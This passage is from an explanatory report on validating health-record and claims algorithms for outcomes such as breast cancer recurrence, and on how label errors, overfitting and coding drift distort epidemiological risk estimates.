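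Cross-validation has a similar weakness. The team has to repeat every choice within each round, including the choice of codes and time windows. If it picks the best rule using all the patients before cross-validation starts, every part of the data has already influenced the choice. The Leeds team avoided this problem by finishing its search for the best features before it scored the chosen models on the held-out patients.

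### Which patients do the Alberta figures rest on?

It can be hard to tell what kind of test produced a figure, as the Alberta trees show. The team first presented them in a 2018 conference abstract, which describes a development set with 60% of the patients and a validation set with the other 40%. The abstract then reports a sensitivity of 94.2% (95% confidence interval 90.1% to 98.4%) for the high-sensitivity tree. Most readers would assume that this result came from the validation set.

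The width of the interval shows that it did not. The study had 121 recurrences, and a random 40% of the patients would include about 48 of them. For a sensitivity of 94.2%, the usual formula gives:

| Recurrences behind the figure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| All 121 | 90.1% to 98.4% |
| About 48 | 87.6% to 100% |

The first row matches the published interval exactly. The abstract's interval for specificity also fits a calculation using all 485 women without a recurrence, rather than 40% of them.

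In the full paper, Xu and colleagues write that the results were similar in the held-out patients and the entire cohort, so they present the figures for the entire cohort and put the held-out results in a supplementary table. The held-out results are an internal validation, but the main figures come mostly from patients whose data were used to build the trees.

Calling the results "similar" understates any gap between the tuning and held-out patients, because the entire cohort includes both groups. Suppose the tree had found 71 of 73 recurrences in the tuning patients (97%) and 43 of 48 in the held-out patients (90%). The figure for the entire cohort would be 114 of 121, the published 94.2%. The held-out result would be less than five percentage points below that figure, but almost eight below the tuning result. With only 48 held-out recurrences, chance alone could also produce or hide a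 gap of that size.

It is also unclear how strictly the team kept the two groups apart. The main text does not state whether the team used only the 60% when it compared time windows, pruned branches by hand and adjusted the penalties for different errors. The trees also changed after the abstract, when the team already had scores for the whole cohort. The high-accuracy version found 107 of the 121 recurrences according to the abstract, but 103 according to the paper. The result got worse, so the change hardly suggests that the team was chasing a better score, but it means the held-out women could have influenced the final trees.

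The Alberta figures probably overstate accuracy only modestly. The trees are short, and their main conditions, such as new chemotherapy a year or more after the first treatment, are ones an oncologist would have chosen anyway. The last step of the high-sensitivity tree, which uses a later mastectomy, is the least secure because it is based on a pattern in nine women that may not recur in others.

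Jung and colleagues then tested their dating method on the same 598 women. The method involves few choices, but it depends on trees that the team had tuned on most of these women. They also recommended the high-accuracy version because its survival results in these women were closest to those from chart review. They acknowledge that the algorithms were "only internally validated" and call for tests in other provinces or countries with universal health systems.

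Xu and colleagues also asked for external validation, but some of their advice would undermine it. They recommend the 365-day window to researchers who do not plan a validation study, and suggest that those who do could test several windows and choose the best. A team that chose a window this way would be tuning the algorithm again, and would need another group of patients to test the new version.

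Later readers can easily lose track of how a method was tested. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates*, published in 2026, describes the Alberta algorithms as "developed and validated". That is accurate, but a researcher can't tell from it which patients the validation figures came from.

### Why independent tests are missing

The most obvious reason is that reading charts takes a lot of work. The Alberta team avoided much of it by starting from two earlier studies whose charts reviewers had already read, and extending the follow-up to September 2017, rather than selecting women at random and reading their charts. As a result, the cohort contained only women at high risk of recurrence.

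Even well-organised groups read few charts. In eMERGE, a US research network that combines health records with genetic data, most sites review 50 to 100 charts to validate an algorithm. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* reports a median of 100 charts at the sites that led the work on an algorithm and 65 at the sites that checked it. If half of 65 patients had the disease, a sensitivity of 80% would be uncertain by about plus or minus 14 percentage points. If the site tuned the algorithm on 60% of those patients and tested it on the other 40%, the uncertainty would rise to about 22 points.

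A shortage of events can also push researchers to test on the data they used for tuning, even when they have plenty of charts. By reporting on all 121 recurrences, the Alberta team obtained an interval about eight points wide. The held-out patients alone would have given one more than 12 points wide. The wider interval would have better described what the team knew about new patients, but it would have looked less impressive in an abstract.

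Privacy law can prevent the most useful test. In *Development and Validation of Claims-based Algorithms for Identifying Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19*, Ishiguro, Mimura and colleagues (2024) wanted rules that would work in Japanese insurance claims. The ideal test would have linked an insurer's claims to a registry of confirmed cases, but Japanese law does not let researchers identify patients directly from insurers' databases. The team instead used claims from one Tokyo hospital, which they could link to that hospital's entries in a national COVID-19 registry. Single-hospital studies are common in Japan for this reason.

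Ishiguro and colleagues scored their four rules for COVID-19 hospitalisation on all 1,192 true cases, without setting any aside for testing. With so few rules and so many cases, this can have inflated the results only slightly. The results for severe disease are less reliable, because there were only 55 severe cases in two years. The abstract highlights one half-year in which sensitivity was 92.3% and PPV 85.7%. These percentages could come from as few as 12 correct labels, among 13 true cases and 14 labelled patients. Over the full two years, none of the rules for severe disease had a PPV above 45.8%. Billing practices changed during the pandemic, so some of the difference may be real, but picking the best of four half-years inflates a result much as picking the best of several rules does.

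Some teams have no medical charts to check their labels against. *A population-based estimation of breast cancer recurrence in northeast Italy* labelled 1,522 of 5,825 women as having had a recurrence. The team modelled its approach on earlier studies, including the Alberta dating study, and judged its results by whether they looked plausible. The 10-year recurrence rate of 20.8% was close to the rate of about 20% in two Dutch studies, but higher than the 16% in a German one.

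A match between overall rates is weak evidence that the right women have the label. More than half of the Italian labels came from breast surgery or a hospital admission coded as breast cancer, and either could also have been for the original tumour. The Italian team says a comparison with medical records is necessary.

A plausibility check can fail to show that a definition misses many cases, as happened with sepsis. One of the best-known sepsis definitions combines codes for infection and organ failure. Its developers first supported it by comparing overall rates and patient characteristics with those of an earlier group of patients. Jolley, Sawka and colleagues (2015) report that a later study checked the definition against charts and found a sensitivity of 50.3%, meaning it missed about half of the cases, and a PPV of 70.7%.

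In New South Wales, the only data available for an early check overlapped with the data the algorithm used. *Estimated incidence of disruptions to event-free survival from non-metastatic cancers* describes rules that infer a recurrence mainly from treatment that resumes after a long break. The team had some laboratory and pathology results for checking early versions, but relied heavily on drug treatment records. These records can confirm that a patient resumed chemotherapy, but not whether the cancer had returned or the patient had taken a long break because of side effects.

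The team later got better evidence by surveying a random sample of patients and their doctors. It compared the answers with the treatment records and changed the rules where the two disagreed, adding, for example, needle biopsies of the lung as a sign of recurrence. This probably improved the rules, but the survey had now been used for tuning, and the team had no second survey to test the revised rules on.

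As a final check, the team showed that patients with the recurrence label died of their cancer sooner than those without it. We would expect this if the labels were right, but for some patients a cancer death was the only sign of recurrence in the data, so the label partly depended on the outcome used to check it.

Differences between health systems also discourage researchers from testing older algorithms. Jung and colleagues had intended to test American algorithms in Alberta instead of building their own. They gave up because billing codes differed and metastasis codes were scarce in Canadian data. Building a new algorithm was the practical solution, but it left the American methods untested in Canada and added another method tested only in Alberta.

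### How common is it?

Reviews show that researchers rarely retest an algorithm on separate patients, but it is less clear from the reviews how often researchers report accuracy from the data used to tune it. Several reviews grade studies with checklists adapted from *Development and use of reporting guidelines* (Benchimol, Manuel and colleagues, 2011). One item is whether the study used a split sample, meaning that it retested the algorithm on a separate group.

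Almost none of the reviewed studies tested their methods on separate data. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* found no split sample in any of 19 studies. In *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis*, which covers hospital discharge data, 11 of 12 studies had no split sample and the twelfth was unclear. *Diagnostic accuracy of administrative data algorithms in the diagnosis of osteoarthritis* checked for a slightly different safeguard, and found that none of its seven studies had a second test in a different population.

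Not all 38 studies necessarily reported inflated results. A study that tests a fixed list of codes has nothing to tune, so it doesn't need to split its sample. For example, the chart review of the well-known sepsis definition counts as a study without a split sample, but it tested a rule that other researchers had already published, which makes it closer to an external validation. The risk of inflated results is greater when one study tests many definitions and readers adopt the one that performs best. One Swedish study in the sepsis review tested 18 definitions.

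Fewer studies have been counted for cancer recurrence. *A Systematic Review of Estimating Breast Cancer Recurrence at the Population-Level* (2020) covers 17 articles. In *Defining Colorectal Cancer Recurrence with Structured-Health Data Algorithms*, Cheng, Veenstra and Bansal (2023) found six studies from the previous ten years, two of which had not compared their algorithm with charts. Among the algorithms that had been compared, sensitivity ranged from 13% to 83%. Neither count shows how many teams tested an algorithm on the data used to tune it, so the Alberta case is an example of the problem but cannot show how common it is.

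Researchers who use machine learning split their data more often, perhaps because overfitting is an obvious danger with the technique. *Systematic literature review of machine learning methods* covers models for supporting medical decisions, not for labeling disease. Every study in it split its data, but only two tested a model externally. *Trends and opportunities in computable clinical phenotyping* reviewed both hand-written and learned algorithms, mostly for health records. Of its 139 studies, 109 (78.4%) used data from a single institution and 28 from several health systems.

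Some algorithms are never checked against patient charts, so their optimism can't be measured. *Electronic Medical Record–Based Case Phenotyping for the Charlson Conditions* covers 299 algorithms for a standard list of serious illnesses, and 114 of them had no chart review, including at least 17 that used machine learning. Studies that use a definition also far outnumber those that test one. Of 156 studies with a definition of Parkinson's disease in *Case Definitions and Data Sources for NNCSS Parkinson Disease Surveillance*, only 23 were validation studies, although some of the other 133 may have used a definition that someone else had tested.

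### When is reusing the same patients acceptable?

If clinicians write a single rule before they see the data, there is no optimism to remove, and the rule is best tested on every available chart. Choosing between two or three rules with hundreds of true cases adds only a point or two of optimism. Requiring such studies to split their charts into tuning and test sets would be wasteful, because the smaller test sample would add more uncertainty than the optimism it removed.

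For a learned algorithm, a held-out split removes most of the optimism within one setting, provided that the team keeps the test patients out of every choice and reports their results. The Manitoba team took this approach in *Evaluation of algorithms using administrative health and structured electronic medical record data*. It reports results for a validation cohort of 1,181 patients with breast cancer, 167 of whom had a recurrence:

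| Algorithm | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions specified in advance | 81.1% | 61.4% |
| Tree learned from data | 68.5% | 75.4% |

Both sensitivities are well below the high-sensitivity Alberta tree's 94.2%. But the algorithms, records and patients all differ, so nobody can tell how much of the gap, if any, comes from overestimating the Alberta tree's sensitivity.

In *Machine Learning Algorithm to Estimate Distant Breast Cancer Recurrence*, Izci, Macq and colleagues tested their algorithm both internally and externally. They selected patients from nine Belgian hospitals. At six of the hospitals, they used 60% of the patients for tuning and 40% for testing, and they kept the other three hospitals for a separate test. Sensitivity was 79.5% in the held-out patients from the six hospitals and 84.1% in the three separate hospitals. The study had only 216 distant recurrences in total,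 so a difference of that size could easily be chance. Because all nine hospitals were under the same national insurance system, the external test was milder than one in another country or on another kind of data.

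## What happens when a method meets patients it was not tuned on?

When researchers have applied algorithms for detecting breast cancer recurrence to new patients, some have stayed about as accurate, but at least one has labelled half of the patients without a recurrence as having one. The worst result came from England, where a team had data on tens of thousands of women for tuning its rules but checked the rules only on women who had had an event.

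### The English rules and the AZURE trial

Probert and colleagues used unusually good recurrence data on 48,192 women with breast cancer to develop their rules for England's national health records, which are not insurance claims. The data came from the West Midlands cancer registry, which contacted individual hospitals from 1997 to 2011 to find out which of its breast cancer patients had had a recurrence.

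The rules found an event for 98.5% of the 22,164 women in this group who had one. But for 8,541 of those women, the first event was a death or a new cancer, which national records capture almost perfectly. Among women whose first event was a recurrence, the rate was still excellent, at 97.5% based on the published counts. The team did not examine how the rules had labelled the other 26,028 women, who had no recorded event, so rules that labelled every woman as having an event would have scored 100%.

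The team then applied the rules to 2,080 English women from AZURE, a trial of the bone-protecting drug zoledronic acid that recruited women with stage II or III breast cancer between 2003 and 2006. The trial invited participants to about 24 clinic visits over ten years, so its records are a good guide to who stayed free of cancer. Those records showed no event for 1,280 of the women, but the rules assigned an event to 649 of these (50.7%), usually a recurrence of unknown type.

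The rules were still good at finding real recurrences. Of the 629 women whose first event in the trial was a recurrence in the same area or elsewhere in the body, the rules found some event for 95.4%, close to the 97.5% in the West Midlands. But the rules failed on specificity, which the team had not measured before.

To find out why, the team selected 150 women, including 100 for whom the rules and the trial disagreed. They allowed for recurrences of unknown type, then reviewed the coded records of the women for whom a mismatch remained. The two main causes had also distorted the recurrence dates. The rules counted cosmetic and reconstructive surgery as treatment of a new tumour, and zoledronic acid as palliative chemotherapy, which doctors give when a cancer has spread. The team wrote new rules for the surgery and used AZURE's dosing schedule to recognise the drug. Disagreements among the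 150 women then fell from 77 to 39.

Probert and colleagues then tested the revised rules on the other 1,930 women, whose data had not been used to make the changes. Among the women without an event, the revised rules gave 22.3% a false one, compared with 48.7% under the original rules. Probert and colleagues rightly call this an internal validation, because these women were in the same trial. A rule based on AZURE's dosing schedule may not help with other patients.

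The remaining errors were not equally common in the two arms of the trial:

| | All 1,930 women | Standard treatment | Zoledronic acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant recurrence: sensitivity | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Distant recurrence: specificity | 91.9% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| Distant recurrence: PPV | 82.2% | 89.3% | 75.8% |
| Any recurrence: sensitivity | 96.6% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| Any recurrence: specificity | 77.7% | 85.2% | 70.0% |
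| Any recurrence: PPV | 65.7% | 74.9% | 58.1% |

Sensitivity was almost identical in the two arms, but women on the drug were about two and a half times as likely to get a false label of distant recurrence. Even after the retuning, the rules were still mistaking some of the infusions for chemotherapy. This changed the apparent effect of the drug:

| Distant recurrence within five years | Zoledronic acid | Standard treatment |
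|---|---|---|
| Trial follow-up | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Revised rules | 26.7% | 19.9% |

In the trial's data, the drug made almost no difference to the risk of distant recurrence, but a researcher who had only the labels would have concluded that it raised the risk by about a third. The rules estimated the risk almost perfectly in women on standard treatment, so a test on ordinary patients would not have revealed this error. The error disappeared after the five years of treatment. Between years five and ten, the rules estimated a 15.2% risk for women in the drug arm, compared with 15.4% in the trial.

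Hospital records from the period did not distinguish the infusions from chemotherapy. England's cancer drug dataset has recorded specific drug names since 2014, and Probert and colleagues expect adding these names to largely solve the problem. The surgery problem is harder to solve. The revised rules found only 45.5% of recurrences in the same breast or nearby lymph nodes, yet they gave a five-year risk of 10.2%, compared with 4.2% in the trial.

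The team later found that ignoring most types of recurrence in the first year raised the specificity for any recurrence from 77.7% to 82.3%. But they chose this change after examining the events of the 1,930 test women, so the test data became tuning data too. They suggest that trials use the rules alone only after the first five years, when specificity for any recurrence was 95.7%. Until then, they suggest that trials either keep seeing patients in clinics or check each labelled event with the hospital.

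### Where accuracy held up better

The Belgian algorithm lost little or no accuracy when it moved to new hospitals. Izci and colleagues built it from insurance claims, hospital discharge data, the cancer registry and death records. Their abstract gives a sensitivity of 79.5%, followed by 84.1% in three new hospitals, but the first figure comes from the tuning patients. In the held-out patients, sensitivity was 83.9%:

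| Patients | Distant recurrences | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning patients, six hospitals | 78 | 79.5% | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| The same patients, cross-validated | 78 | 71.8% | 98.2% | 77.8% |
| Held-out patients, same six hospitals | 56 | 83.9% | 96.7% | 68.1% |
| Patients from three other hospitals | 82 | 84.1% | 98.2% | 84.1% |

The confidence interval for the three new hospitals runs from 74.4% to 91.3%, which makes a large fall in sensitivity unlikely.

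The algorithm's design explains part of this stability. It is a decision tree with only three conditions. It labels a woman as having a recurrence if she died of breast cancer, or if she had both a follow-up meeting of the cancer team at least 270 days after diagnosis and five or more CT scans in a year. The chart reviewers also had instructions to count a death from breast cancer as a recurrence, so the label and the reference standard agree almost automatically for women who died of the disease.

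According to the published counts, 49 women in the three new hospitals died of breast cancer. If the reviewers counted all 49 as recurrences, the tree found only 20 of the other 33 recurrences, or about 61%. The same calculation for all nine hospitals gives 42 of 80. The algorithm may be good enough for counting recurrences over many years but much weaker for finding women who are living with one.

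The team also found that most of the women whose recurrences the algorithm had missed at one hospital had few relevant claims. Izci and colleagues think that doctors had often withheld treatment because of age or other illness, or that the sponsor of a clinical trial had paid for it. Retuning the tree would not help much with these cases, because the evidence is not in the data.

In Manitoba, the test patients came from a later period. The team tuned its algorithms on patients diagnosed from 2004 to 2007 and tested them on patients diagnosed from 2008 to 2012, using claims, registry data and structured clinic records. It deliberately included extra high-risk patients in the test group to obtain enough recurrences, then weighted the results to restore the normal mix. *Evaluation of algorithms using administrative health and structured electronic medical record data* reports these sensitivities:

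| Algorithm | Tuning patients | Later patients | Later patients, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, conditions specified in advance | 83.3% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| Breast cancer, learned tree | 78.0% | 73.7% | 68.5% |
| Colorectal cancer, conditions specified in advance | 88.1% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| Colorectal cancer, learned tree | 71.4% | 64.7% | 62.6% |

For breast cancer, the learned tree lost almost ten percentage points, while the rule that experts had specified in advance lost two, as we would expect if tuning had inflated the tree's earlier result. But for colorectal cancer, the expert rule lost slightly more than the tree, even though nobody had tuned the rule on the earlier patients. Chance could explain much of the rule's fall, because each figure comes from only about 130 recurrences. The patients also differed, since the later group included stage I colorectal cancers and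 the earlier group had only stages II and III.

The mix of patients also mattered for breast cancer. The team had tuned the tree only on tumour types with a high recurrence rate. More than half of the tree's drop in performance appears only after weighting, which suggests that it was worse at finding recurrences of lower-risk tumours.

### Why did the English rules fail so badly?

The biggest difference is probably that the English team didn't use women without events when it developed its rules. The Belgian team selected 300 women at random from each hospital, so about nine in ten had no distant recurrence. A candidate tree that produced many false positives would therefore have scored badly. If Probert and colleagues had applied their first rules to the 26,028 West Midlands women without an event, they would probably have noticed the problem with reconstructive surgery. They would have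 been less likely to notice the problem with zoledronic acid, because few of those women would have been taking it to prevent a recurrence.

In the English test, the new patients' care also differed more from that of the patients used for tuning. Half of the women in AZURE received an unusual treatment that looked like a recurrence in the records. The Belgian algorithm has not been tested on a comparable difference in care. Its test patients came from the same insurance system and the same six years of diagnoses as the patients it was tuned on.

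It is less clear whether some kinds of evidence transfer better than others. Izci and colleagues included many treatment indicators among the inputs to their program, but the resulting algorithm used none of them. They suggest that hospitals may differ more in how they treat patients than in how they investigate them. In the English results, both main errors came from treatments given for another purpose, which is a warning for algorithms that rely mainly on treatment, such as the Alberta trees in *Development and validation of case-finding algorithms for recurrence of breast cancer*. But the English results don't show that diagnosis codes would have done better.

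How well a method transfers also depends on what it has to detect. Inoue and colleagues tuned their stomach cancer algorithm on Japanese hospital claims until it met their accuracy targets, then tested it unchanged. Its sensitivity was 98.0% in other periods at the same two hospitals and 98.9% at a small community hospital. The algorithm looks for the first treatment of a new cancer, which is much easier to recognise than a recurrence in someone who has already had treatment. The test was also fairly easy because the test periods fell between and just after the two tuning periods, leaving little time for medical practice to change.

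The size and variety of the test population may explain why early results for cancer recurrence looked so good. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Measuring Cancer Recurrence in the United States*, Warren and Yabroff (2015) reviewed claims-based methods and found promising results in small studies at single institutions, but substantial limitations in larger, population-based ones. Two of the earlier studies that the Manitoba team describes follow this pattern. One, with 45 Medicare patients, had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 97%. The other tested many algorithms for four cancers in 6,227 patients, and sensitivity ranged from 6% to 85%. The range is wide partly because the study tested many algorithms, but it also shows that a single good result can be misleading.

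Warren and Yabroff suggest that health record software could prompt doctors to report recurrences in a standard form, that registries could collect them from electronic pathology reports, and that insurers could require doctors to state them on claims. These changes would reduce the need to infer recurrences.

### The same algorithm in a lower-risk population

Even an algorithm whose sensitivity and specificity hold up in new patients can have a much lower PPV there, as the earlier calculation for the high-sensitivity Alberta tree showed. The table extends that calculation to 1,000 women in groups with different recurrence rates, keeping the tree's sensitivity at 94.2% and its specificity at 93.7%:

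| Women with a recurrence | Correctly labelled | Falsely labelled | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 188 | 50 | 79% |
| 100 (10%) | 94 | 57 | 62% |
| 50 (5%) | 47 | 60 | 44% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 62 | 13% |

As recurrence becomes rarer, there are fewer women with a recurrence for the algorithm to find and slightly more without one whom it can falsely label. When 5% of women have had a recurrence, more than half of those the algorithm labels as recurrent have not had one.

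The same result follows from odds. A woman with a recurrence is about 15 times as likely to get the label as a woman without one (94.2% divided by 6.3%), so the label multiplies the odds of recurrence by about 15. If 20% of women have a recurrence, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to about 15 to 4, a probability of 79%. If 5% do, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to about 15 to 19, a probability of 44%. To keep PPV at 79% in the second group, the tree would need a specificity of about 98.7%.

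*Evaluating The Accuracy Of Medicare Risk Adjustment For Alzheimer's Disease* compared dementia diagnosis codes in Medicare claims from 2016 to 2018 with clinicians' judgements from health records. Of the people with a dementia code, 34% did not have the disease, even though only 3.2% of the people without dementia had a code. The first figure is so much higher because only 7.5% of the whole group had dementia. Low prevalence causes the same problem for rare cancers. *Identifying incident oral and pharyngeal cancer cases using Medicare claims* describes an algorithm with high sensitivity and specificity but a low positive predictive value.

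The English results would also be worse in ordinary patients. About 28% of the 1,930 women in AZURE had a distant recurrence, partly because the trial did not recruit women with stage I cancer. In a group where only 10% had one, PPV would fall from 82% to 57%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but a different mix of patients can change them too. When the Manitoba team weighted its results towards lower-risk breast cancers, the learned tree's sensitivity fell by about five percentage points and its specificity rose from 96.4% to 97.0%. A team that wants to know the PPV in its own patients therefore has to read some of their charts as well as use the formula.

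### When the records change

An algorithm can also become less accurate without moving anywhere, because codes, treatments and payment rules change over time. This is known as drift.

The most abrupt example is the American switch to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015. The old system had 14,567 codes, and the new one had 71,486 by 2017. Only about 5% of the old codes have an exact equivalent, so someone has to decide which new codes belong in each disease category. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in the claims of more than 18 million privately insured Americans. In two widely used systems for grouping codes, the prevalence of about 16% of the categories immediately rose or fell by at least 20%.

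The number of people in one heart attack category rose by 131.5% because the designers of that grouping system had begun to include a common type of heart attack that they had previously placed elsewhere. The other system already included that type, and its heart attack category hardly changed. A check in late 2015 would have missed the change in labels for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, because doctors seldom used many of the new codes for it until 2017. Ellis and colleagues did not compare the codes with patients' charts, so their study shows that the number of labels changed but not which version was more accurate.

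Researchers who reuse an old algorithm have to update its codes, and the updated version is partly untested. *Association between prolactin increasing antipsychotic use and the risk of breast cancer* used a 2004 algorithm that its developers had validated in Medicare claims. The researchers added newer diagnosis and procedure codes themselves and applied the algorithm to Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. The original validation covers neither the added codes nor Medicaid's patients.

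A drug can also stop being a reliable sign of a disease. GLP-1 drugs began as a treatment for type 2 diabetes, so a prescription was once good evidence of the disease, but many people now take them to lose weight. *Incidence of GLP‐1 receptor agonist use by women of reproductive age* followed women aged 18 to 49 through Australian general practice records. In 2011, almost no women without a diabetes diagnosis started one of these drugs. In 2022, 90.5% of the women who started one had no diagnosis of type 2 diabetes.

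American claims show the change too. In *Type 1 and Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus Identification Using ICD-10-CM Codes*, Noman, Kumparatana and colleagues (2026) found that 47.0% of people who started a GLP-1 drug in 2024 had no diabetes code in the previous year. Some may have had uncoded diabetes, so the share without the disease could be lower. The source is a short conference abstract by employees of the company that supplied the data, but its result is consistent with the Australian study.

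Some teams have adapted older methods to changes in prescribing. In *Economic burden of type 2 diabetes management in France*, Guerci, Blanc‐Bisson and colleagues (2026) reused a method from a study of 2013 claims that identified diabetes partly from prescriptions. They excluded people whose only evidence of diabetes was a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug that doctors now also prescribe for heart and kidney failure. This affected only 2% of prescriptions in their 2022 data, but it also removes people with diabetes whose only diabetes drug is one of these.

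GLP-1 drugs had been available for years before their use for weight loss became common, so a team that watched only for new drugs would have missed this change in use. This suggests that Probert and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that their rules will rarely need to be validated again once they work well. They reason that new treatments and datasets do not arrive often.

Payment rules can cause drift as well. From 2019, a dementia diagnosis increased what Medicare would pay a private Medicare Advantage plan for a patient. Zissimopoulos, Joyce and Jacobson (2023), in *Trends in Incident Dementia Diagnosis Before and After Medicare Risk Adjustment*, compared new diagnoses in these plans with those in traditional Medicare, where the rule did not apply:

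| People with a new dementia diagnosis | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Traditional Medicare | 4.3% | – | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The rate fell every year in traditional Medicare. It had also been falling in Medicare Advantage, but it rose by 7.8% in 2019, the first year the diagnoses counted towards payment. The timing and the contrast between the programmes make the payment rule the most likely cause, although people were also moving between them.

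Zissimopoulos and colleagues could not tell whether the extra diagnoses were correct. Earlier evidence suggests either is possible, because many of the dementia codes in the Medicare claims from 2016 to 2018 were false, but 22.7% of people with dementia had no code for it. The new codes would have raised sensitivity if they were mostly correct, or lowered specificity if they were mostly wrong. Either way, accuracy figures from before 2019 would be wrong for later Medicare Advantage records, and a researcher who used them might mistake the effect of a change in payment for a change in the disease.

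## How do label errors change research conclusions?

Most studies that use labels count events in two groups of patients and compare the counts. Wrong labels change both counts. The effect on the comparison depends on how many errors there are, how common the event is, and whether one group has more errors than the other.

### From error rates to a wrong risk ratio

Suppose that a share *p* of a group truly has the event. The algorithm finds some of these people and wrongly labels some of the others, so the risk that a researcher observes is:

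observed risk = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

*Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), uses the same equation for errors in recording what people were exposed to.

Take a drug that doubles the risk of a disease from 5% to 10%, and an algorithm with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
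|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 5% |
| Correctly labelled | 80% × 10% = 8% | 80% × 5% = 4% |
| Falsely labelled | 5% × 90% = 4.5% | 5% × 95% = 4.75% |
| Observed risk | 12.5% | 8.75% |

The risk ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.43, so the researcher would report that the drug raises the risk by 43% instead of the true 100%. With perfect specificity, the ratio would stay at 2.0 (8% divided by 4%), as in the earlier example of a drug's side effect.

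The risk difference behaves more simply. Subtracting one group's formula from the other's gives:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Here the five-point difference shrinks by a quarter, to 3.75 points. It would also shrink by a quarter for a rare disease, but the risk ratio would fall much closer to 1. If the true risks were 1% and 0.5%, the same algorithm would give a ratio of 1.07 instead of 2, and most researchers would conclude that the drug was harmless.

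### When one group has more errors

So far the algorithm has made errors at the same rate in both groups, which epidemiologists call non-differential misclassification. If the rates differ, the misclassification is differential, and the result can move in either direction:

| True risks (drug, no drug) | Sensitivity (drug, no drug) | Specificity (drug, no drug) | Observed risks | Observed ratio |
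|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 95%, 95% | 12.5%, 8.75% | 1.43 |
| 10%, 5% | 90%, 60% | 100%, 100% | 9%, 3% | 3.0 |
| 10%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 98%, 92% | 9.8%, 11.6% | 0.84 |
| 10%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 90%, 95% | 17%, 8.75% | 1.94 |
| 5%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 90%, 95% | 13.5%, 8.75% | 1.54 |

An observed ratio of 0.84 makes a drug that doubles the risk look protective. The ratio of 1.94 is close to the true value of 2 only by chance, because false labels in both groups lower the ratio and the extra false labels in the drug group raise it again. If the drug had no effect, the same error rates would make it appear to raise the risk by 54%. This kind of error occurred in the AZURE trial, where the English rules mistook infusions of the trial drug for chemotherapy.

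Differences in medical attention are a more common cause. IARC gives the example of women who work night shifts, who may be less likely to attend breast screening. Doctors may then miss more of their cancers, and a study would underestimate any harm from night work. If patients on a new drug are monitored more closely, they have more chances to receive a code, and a study would overestimate any harm from the drug.

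Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that errors in the outcome can distort a relative risk by up to 48%. That figure can hold only in particular cases, because the formula has no such limit. For example, the ratio of 0.84 in the table is 58% below the true value.

### Does random error only weaken an effect?

Researchers often defend an imperfect algorithm by arguing that its errors are random, so they can only have weakened the effect, and the true effect must be at least as large as the one they found. Official guidance supports a cautious version of this argument. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* says to expect non-differential errors in exposure to bias results towards no effect, "with some exceptions". IARC expects the same of non-differential errors in the outcome.

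When the outcome is yes or no and the error rates are exactly equal in both groups, the formula always gives an average observed difference, across many studies, that is smaller than the true one. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) point out in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that researchers often apply this result to a single study. In the example with a true ratio of 2.0 and an average observed ratio of 1.43, roughly one in eight studies with 200 people per group would report a ratio above 2.0 by chance. A researcher with one of those results would be wrong to assume that the true ratio was even higher.

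Label errors aren't guaranteed to weaken an estimated effect when their rates are only approximately equal in the groups being compared, as *How far from non-differential* (2008) demonstrates with examples. Suppose a drug has no effect on a disease that 1% of people get, and the algorithm's sensitivity is 80% in both groups. If its specificity is 99.0% among people on the drug and 99.5% among the others, the observed risks are 1.79% and 1.30%, a ratio of 1.38 instead of the true 1. A validation study could hardly detect this difference in specificity. If reviewers read the charts of 500 people without the disease in each group, they would expect five false labels among those on the drug and two or three among the others.

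Claims are especially prone to another exception, in which the exposure and the outcome come from the same records and share the same errors. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists it among the exceptions and gives the example of a questionnaire that asks people about both. Suppose that 20% of 10,000 people have migraine, that 10% have gallstones, and that the two are unrelated. Half of the people see doctors often and get a code for every illness they have. The other half rarely go, and get a code for one illness in five:

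| | People | With a gallstone code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine code | 1,200 | 104 | 8.7% |
| No migraine code | 8,800 | 496 | 5.6% |

Doctors miss gallstones equally often in people with and without migraine, so the error is non-differential. But people with a migraine code appear to have 1.54 times the risk of gallstones, only because they are more likely to go to the doctor and so to have their gallstones diagnosed.

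In studies that compare several doses, errors in the recorded dose can make a harmless dose look harmful. Suppose 1,000 people take no drug, 1,000 take a low dose and 1,000 take a high dose. Only the high dose is harmful, and it raises the risk from 5% to 15%. If 30% of the high-dose patients pay cash for some of their prescriptions, the claims will place them in the low-dose group. That group's observed risk rises to 7.3%, so the low dose appears to increase the risk by almost half. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990) show in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect* that such errors can also reverse a trend, so that risk seems to fall as the dose rises.

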